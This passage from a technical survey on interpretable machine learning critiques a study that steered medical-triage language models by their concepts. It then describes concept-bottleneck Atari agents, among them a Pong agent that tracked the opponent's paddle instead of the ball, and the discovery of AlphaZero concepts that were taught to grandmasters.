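Some gap probably remains, since a model can represent a concept without relying on it, as with the latent for conscientiousness. But the 53-point figure doesn't measure that gap.

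### What counted as a miss

The list of phrases caused many of the apparent misses. The prompt told the models that a care coordinator had passed on the message, so Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The list contained "contact your provider" and "call your doctor", but not this wording or "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example of an action. With a better list, Qwen's count of caught hazards rose from 65 to 105, so the scoring had caused about half of its 79 misses.

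The list of phrases also suits some hazards poorly. A good answer to a privacy problem might withhold information from a relative, which matches none of them. Privacy problems, skipped prescriptions and errors in medication lists account for 39 of Steerling's 85 misses.

Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring doesn't bias the comparison because it affects steered and unsteered answers equally. This is doubtful for the shifts at layers 22 and 23, because the team also used the list to decide which hazards counted as caught when it computed the direction. If caught and missed hazards differed partly in wording, the direction would include that difference. A shift along it could then change "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor", which the program would count as a corrected error.

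### What Steerling's concepts are

Basu and colleagues describe the 33,732 named concepts in Steerling as medical concepts from a curated atlas, but Guide Labs describes them as a general collection. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that 8% of the concepts, or about 2,700, belong to medicine, 38% to science, and 15% each to technology and the social sciences.

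*Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes how the company made the collection. A language model tagged 44 million passages of web text, code, mathematics and other writing. A program then grouped about 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and the language model gave each cluster a name, such as "orbital mechanics" or "ancient Mesopotamian studies".

Guide Labs tested whether people can recognise such concepts by showing annotators the words most associated with each of 100 concepts. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, they rated machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 3.50 for names written by other people. The names are mostly usable, but these results don't show that a physician would find the concepts needed for triage.

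No physician chose the concepts for the experiment either. The selection used the absolute difference in activation between caught and missed hazards, so a concept more active in *missed* hazards could also be among the 20. Setting all 20 to the same value would then push some of them the wrong way. The selected concepts' average activation was 0.053 in caught hazards and 0.051 in missed ones, so they hardly distinguished the two. This may explain why suppressing the supposed hazard concepts worked best, even though removing real signs of danger should have caused more misses.

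Steerling's original answers were also close to arbitrary, since it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. After the team suppressed random concepts, it flagged 44 of the 132 physician-written hazards, or a third. It corrected 26 earlier misses and lost 29 correct detections. If it had picked a new third at random, it would have corrected about 28 and lost about 31.

This is probably because the team generated the original answers by sampling words at random, so even a small change could lead to a different answer. They report switching to a fixed choice of words only for the shifts at layers 22 and 23. Running Steerling twice, changing only the random seed, would have shown how many verdicts flip by chance.

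This version of Steerling is a base model, trained to continue text and not to follow instructions (Nguyen, 2026, *Steering Interpretable Language Models*), so weak results are less surprising. Guide Labs has since trained a version that follows instructions.

### What the override can reach

Steerling computes the score of each possible next word y as a sum of three parts:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + e · W_y

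Here k is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by its activation. The vector u is the same kind of sum for concepts that the model learned without labels, about 100,000 according to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). The vector e is the remainder, and W_y is the list of output weights for word y.

Guide Labs calculates that concepts supply about 88% of the total size of these contributions, but this includes unlabelled concepts. The override changes only k, so information about a hazard can still reach the answer through u and e, as it can through a side channel in an image model.

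The network computes the sum at the end, just before it selects a word. Suppose "allergic reactions" adds twice its activation to the score of "allergy" and a tenth of its activation to the score of "call". Raising the activation from 0.05 to 0.55 then adds 1.0 to the score of "allergy" and only 0.05 to that of "call". The model would write more about allergies without becoming much more likely to recommend a phone call. The change affects the earlier layers, which interpret the message, only through the words the model has already written.

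Basu and colleagues blame the failure partly on sparsity, because 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01. The average case still had about 27 concepts above 0.01, which seems reasonable for a short message about a few topics.

Guide Labs steers the model differently, by adding a concept's direction to the activations at many layers and adjusting the strength for each concept. Nguyen tested this on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, using a language model as the judge. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while text quality fell by 16%. The concepts can therefore influence what Steerling writes about, but this test didn't measure whether they can correct a decision. Basu and colleagues did not try this form of steering.

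### A dictionary that was hardly sparse

The result for the sparse autoencoder is weak evidence about autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 tokens from the 400 cases, fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 latents. About 1,455 latents, or 9%, were active at each token, compared with under 1% in the medical model that predicted deaths after intensive care. When so many latents combine to represent each token, a single one is unlikely to have a clear meaning.

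The choice of latents may also have left little to correct. These latents distinguish hazards from harmless cases, and a missed hazard is still a hazard, so they may already have been near their usual strength in the cases Qwen missed. Setting them to that strength would then change almost nothing.

Even so, it is odd that no verdict changed, including with random latents. The team passed the activations through the autoencoder, and its reconstruction errors would normally change at least a few answers. They suggest that later layers compensated for a change at a single layer, but their shifts at layers 22 and 23 also changed only one layer at a time and did alter the verdicts. The edited activations may not have reached the rest of the model, which would be worth checking.

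### Steering with better-chosen latents

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that autoencoders can steer much better when people choose the latents using labelled data. It used AxBench, a test in which a model must follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. The AxBench paper had concluded in 2025 that even simple baselines beat autoencoders.

Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own questions. For each latent in two layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag that best matched this pattern. They kept only tags with enough posts, removed latents with little direct effect on the output, and took the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. Their dictionaries had about 131,000 latents, with only 10 or 11 active per token.

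They then clamped each latent at 20 strengths and generated answers to 20 instructions at each strength. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. Jørgensen and Hansen used cross-validation to choose a separate strength for each latent, whereas Basu and colleagues tried only two settings for all of theirs.

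On several forums, the steered model scored about as well as the benchmark's version of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. It did much better than autoencoders had in the original test, but worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" that makes the model less useful in production.

Their task is also easier than triage in that a latent for baseball can succeed by making words about baseball more likely, while a triage model has to classify a particular patient correctly. This may explain why they lost little by skipping the check on each latent's effect and relying on its match with a tag.

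For other tasks, a statistical match is a poor guide to which latents affect the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared ways of choosing latents in four model-autoencoder pairs. In one example, a model had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

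They recommend estimating the effect of the planned change from the gradient. The estimate uses Mu and Chen's attribution formula for discharge notes, but replaces the latent's strength with the planned change in that strength. A latent can track hazards closely and still have an estimated effect near zero. When Guo and colleagues removed single latents, gradient estimates correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe did so in only 17% to 35%, probably because probes often predict no change. Basu and colleagues chose their latents with a statistical test of association, so they may have picked ones with little influence on the answer.

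Other results suggest that steering works for some concepts and models but not others. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tests 150 concepts across 1.4 million steered texts. A classifier partly predicted whether steering would succeed from activations in the first steps of generation, with an F1 score of about 0.7 on new concepts. Strong steering also tends to make text less fluent. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports that a model with built-in bottlenecks lost less fluency than an ordinary model and had a higher best concept score (0.23 compared with 0.18).

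Most of these tests measure whether a topic appears in the text. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) similarly describes suppressing concepts to stop Steerling from giving instructions for explosives. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* comes closer to correcting a decision. In its examples, steering along a direction for honesty makes Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, reveal things it otherwise conceals. A fault that affects many answers in the same way may be easier to correct by steering than a missed drug interaction, where the right correction depends on the patient.

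### Why training could give a different result

Basu and colleagues tested only changes made while a model runs, and they acknowledge that changing its weights might work better. To see why, suppose a triage score adds two activations, one for signs of danger and one for an alarmed tone. A dangerous case described calmly has activations of (2, 0) and a score of 2. A harmless message in an alarmed tone has (0, 3) and a score of 3. Adding the same steering vector to both raises their scores equally, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for a warning, so any setting that catches the dangerous case also flags the harmless one.

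If a physician says that tone should not count, a practitioner can train the model with a penalty on that concept. With weights of 1 for danger and 0 for tone, the scores become 2 and 0, and a threshold of 1 separates the cases. Steering applies the same shift for every patient, although its effect on the answers can vary because a language model is not a simple sum. Training can instead use the labels to find which changes improve the predictions. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that suppressing concepts during fine-tuning reduced reliance on spurious cues.

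The physicians in the triage study judged only whether each case was a hazard, and statistical methods determined which considerations counted, so the study does not test any kind of importance feedback. A direct test would ask physicians, for instance, whether a patient's age or a known allergy should count for more, then train one model with their answers and another with only the hazard labels. It would compare both models' misses and false alarms on new messages, with physicians reading the models' responses instead of a program searching them for phrases.

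## Pong and chess: concepts for game-playing agents

Unlike a triage model, which judges one message at a time, a game-playing agent makes a long series of decisions, and the reason for a move may lie many steps ahead. Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try out actions and training favours those that lead to more reward, such as points. Nobody labels the right action, so an agent can pick up any habit that earns reward.

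A strong agent may also use concepts that experts don't have. The chess program AlphaZero plays better than any person, and even a world champion may have to learn one of its concepts before commenting on it. In the video game Pong, by contrast, anyone who knows the rules can tell whether a concept should guide the agent's moves.

### From pixels to a readable rule

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for Atari video games that choose their actions from named concepts. Like the knee model, these "successive concept bottleneck agents", or SCoBots, compute concepts before the final output, but they do so in stages:

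1. An object detector ω turns the screen x into a list of objects, each with properties such as its type, position and size.
2. A set of fixed functions μ computes relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A person can add or remove functions.
3. An action selector ρ picks an action from these numbers.

The whole agent is ρ(μ(ω(x))), so ω and μ together correspond to g, and ρ corresponds to f. The action selector starts as a small neural network, because networks are easier to train by reinforcement learning. After training, the researchers convert it into a decision tree that a person can read.

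Relations between objects matter because a single object's position rarely determines the right action. If the ball is at height 130, the paddle should move one way from height 100 and the other way from height 160. The vertical distance between ball and paddle, +30 or −30, determines the direction. In a real example from a skiing game, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

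The agents also receive each object's previous position, from which μ can compute its velocity. Even so, the tree explains only the next action, not a plan.

### The wrong paddle

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the game controls one of them. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. A SCoBot trained without human guidance averaged 17.2, better than the human reference score of 14.6.

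When Delfosse and colleagues read the agent's decision tree, they found that it chose moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and at least partly ignored the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights are almost interchangeable (correlation 0.996). The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

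To check this, they hid the opponent but let it keep playing. The scores of the SCoBot and of ordinary deep agents, which learn directly from pixels, fell to the level of random play (−20.7 in the normal game).

Heatmaps of the deep agents had not revealed the fault. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible because a good player might watch the opponent to aim past it. The decision tree was more informative because it showed which relation the agent used and which action followed from it. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of altered Atari games, includes a milder test for this fault, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball.

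### Removing a concept or adding a reward

The correction was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and retrain the agent. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with the opponent hidden. In the normal game it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the correction and 16.4 for a deep agent. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so someone who looked only at the normal score would not have noticed the fault or its correction.

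A person could also delete just the vertical distance between the paddles. But if the action selector still received both paddles' positions, it could calculate the distance by subtracting one from the other. Deleting the opponent prevents this, although the agent can then no longer aim away from the opponent's paddle. In the bird photographs, the model relied on "bamboo" instead after users deleted "forest" and "tree". The Pong agent had no such substitute, probably because it received only a few objects, with exact positions.

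The other form of feedback is an extra reward computed from the concepts:

R = Σₖ αₖcₖ

Here cₖ is the value of relation k, and the expert chooses αₖ, which is negative for any value the agent should keep small. With α = −0.01 for the vertical distance between paddle and ball, a distance of 30 pixels subtracts 0.3 points at each step, and a distance of 5 pixels subtracts 0.05.

A reward of this kind also helps when an action's result is delayed. To score in Pong, an agent usually has to hit the ball with the edge of its paddle, and an untrained agent manages this about once in 2,230 steps. Rewarding it for staying level with the ball cut the interval to about 820 steps. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents trained this way also didn't rely on the opponent's paddle.

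Deleting a concept limits the information an agent can use, while a reward changes which behaviour the agent is encouraged to learn, and it can encourage the wrong one. In the skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent for approaching the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them. It skied through only after they added a reward for speed.

In Kangaroo, the problem was the game's own scoring. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tended to stay there. Agents trained with an extra reward for progress towards the top completed the level.

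The table gives average scores over three training runs. "Guided" agents had concepts removed and, in some games, extra rewards.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
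| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Guidance helped most in Skiing, Seaquest and Kangaroo, but it made the Boxing agent clearly worse. For Boxing, the researchers had removed the objects' previous positions, so the agent could no longer tell how its opponent was moving. That may be why it did worse. If so, the researchers made an ordinary expert error by judging an important concept unimportant.

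The comparison with deep agents depends on the version of the game. In these versions, the agent's last action sometimes repeats at random. In an older version without random repeats, deep agents scored 20.9 in Pong and 13,297 in Kangaroo, though an agent can get a high Kangaroo score by punching monkeys.

Delfosse and colleagues chose the concepts and rewards themselves, and no outside expert took part. This is reasonable for games whose rules are quick to learn.

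### Finding the objects

The experiments also assumed that the first stage, object detection, was perfect. The software read the objects from the game's memory instead of detecting them in the picture, so the agent always knew exactly where the ball was. The researchers left out games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent needs to know the layout of a maze as well as the positions of objects.

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces the ready-made objects with an object detector that learns without labels, and replaces the decision tree with a set of rules. The learned detector makes the method usable outside Atari, but its mistakes carry over into every relation computed from its output.

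Learning the relations themselves is riskier still. *GRAIL* (2026) describes an agent that learns spatial concepts such as "left of ladder" while it plays. In Kangaroo it earned reasonable scores even though some concepts were systematically wrong. It confused ladders on different floors, and its "on ladder" concept favoured the top floor even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earns a large reward. This resembles leakage in the knee models, since a value that should describe a position also reflects how promising it is. A person who told this agent to give more weight to being on a ladder might be telling it to value the top floor.

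*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), the broadest test so far, ran several kinds of agent on about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes make the game easier for a person. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. An agent that does worse on an easier game has probably learned a shortcut. The researchers tested 128 people on 15 of the altered games, after 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original, to check that the altered games were no harder.

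People adapted far better than the agents, all of which lost performance. SCoBots lost the least, about 20%. However, IMPALA, a deep agent with a larger network, still beat expert human scores on average in the altered games. Named concepts therefore seem to make an agent less fragile, but they don't remove every shortcut, and someone still has to look for the rest.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

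AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its network nevertheless represents many concepts that human players use. An expert could comment on those straight away. But the overlap may be only partial. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level, and detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones.

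Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't yet have. The methods used on the eye scans need an expert to sort examples first, which is impossible for a concept nobody knows. Schut and colleagues instead used AlphaZero's preferences. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible lines of play, prefers one and rejects others. If a concept leads AlphaZero to prefer a line, that concept should be more strongly present there than in a rejected line.

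Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activations t moves into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the activations at the same point in a rejected one. The concept direction v is the solution to:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. The conditions as written also allow v = 0, so a usable version has to require a positive margin.

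In an example with two activations, two moves and a margin of 1, the preferred line has activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the rejected line has (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The differences, preferred minus rejected, are (2, 0) and (2, −1). The smallest v whose dot product with each difference is at least 1 is (0.5, 0), so the concept depends only on the first activation. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

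Because the conditions cover a whole sequence of moves, v can represent an idea that takes several moves to carry out. Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off later, which makes v less likely to mix several ideas.

The search covered only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% of the points in a match. The difference between them reflects something AlphaZero learned late, which probably isn't elementary.

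### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

This search produces many directions, but most are useless because they represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collected positions that satisfy the conditions for v, called prototypes, and divided them into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on the finished version's move probabilities for the training set, then counted how often the two agreed on the test set.

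A weak player improves by studying any strong player's moves, so Schut and colleagues trained a comparison group of students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students who had studied a concept's prototypes improved significantly more, both on the concept and on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level on the concept that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. They report that keeping only the concepts a student could learn removed 97.6% of the candidates.

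The second filter tests whether the concept is new to people. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and computed the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild v from k directions of each kind:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

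The errors are squared distances. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the main direction is (1, 0) for human games and (0, 1) for AlphaZero's, the error is 0.8² = 0.64 for human games and 0.6² = 0.36 for AlphaZero's, so the novelty is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every k tested. This filter removed another 27.1%, so about 175 of 10,000 candidates would survive both filters.

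"New" here means poorly represented in grandmasters' games. The filter could also pass an idea that players know but rarely get to use, so it can't replace asking an expert.

### Four grandmasters

The four participants were current or former world champions. Each first tried puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

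| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |

The last row contains a misprint, since 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9 points. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives this player's scores as 38% and 44%, which fits 7 of 16. If the score was 7 of 16, the four players' combined total rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24.

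Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The gain probably isn't pure chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

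The larger problem is that the cause of the gain is unclear. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who studied other AlphaZero positions, although they had made that comparison for the student networks. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect surprising moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. The puzzles in one round may also have been harder than those in the other, since they were allocated at random with only four per concept in each round. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

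Players can also match AlphaZero's move without understanding the reason for it. Their written comments provide a little evidence of understanding, because some explain the plan behind the move as well as naming the move.

### Feedback on a concept without a name

One of the puzzles shows why an expert's first opinion of such a concept may be unhelpful. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's position, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In the main line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because the pawn has been weakened; otherwise White would be losing.

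A queen is usually valued at nine points, and a bishop and knight together at six. A grandmaster asked for importance feedback might reasonably have said that AlphaZero should give more weight to keeping its queen. That advice is good in most positions, but training it into the network could have removed the plan. In Pong, by contrast, the objection to watching the opponent's paddle was clearly right from the start, and hiding the opponent confirmed it.

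The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two afterwards. Even then, it isn't obvious what the grandmaster would be commenting on, because Schut and colleagues admit that the common idea behind the puzzles is hard to state. They compared the concept's direction with those of known concepts and found links to "space", the amount of the board a player controls, and to recapturing pieces. Calling the concept "space" would make it easy to discuss, but experts would then comment on what they already mean by that word.

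Examples can convey a concept that has no name, as the image patches did for users judging the bird photographs. But each of these puzzles took a world-class player a long time to analyse, whereas a patch takes seconds to judge. The researchers suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which might show them where an idea stops working.

Schut and colleagues did not use the grandmasters' comments to change AlphaZero. Chess would be a good place to try this because the result is easy to check. A practitioner could use a grandmaster's objection to a concept to train one copy of the network, leave another copy unchanged, and have the two play a long match.
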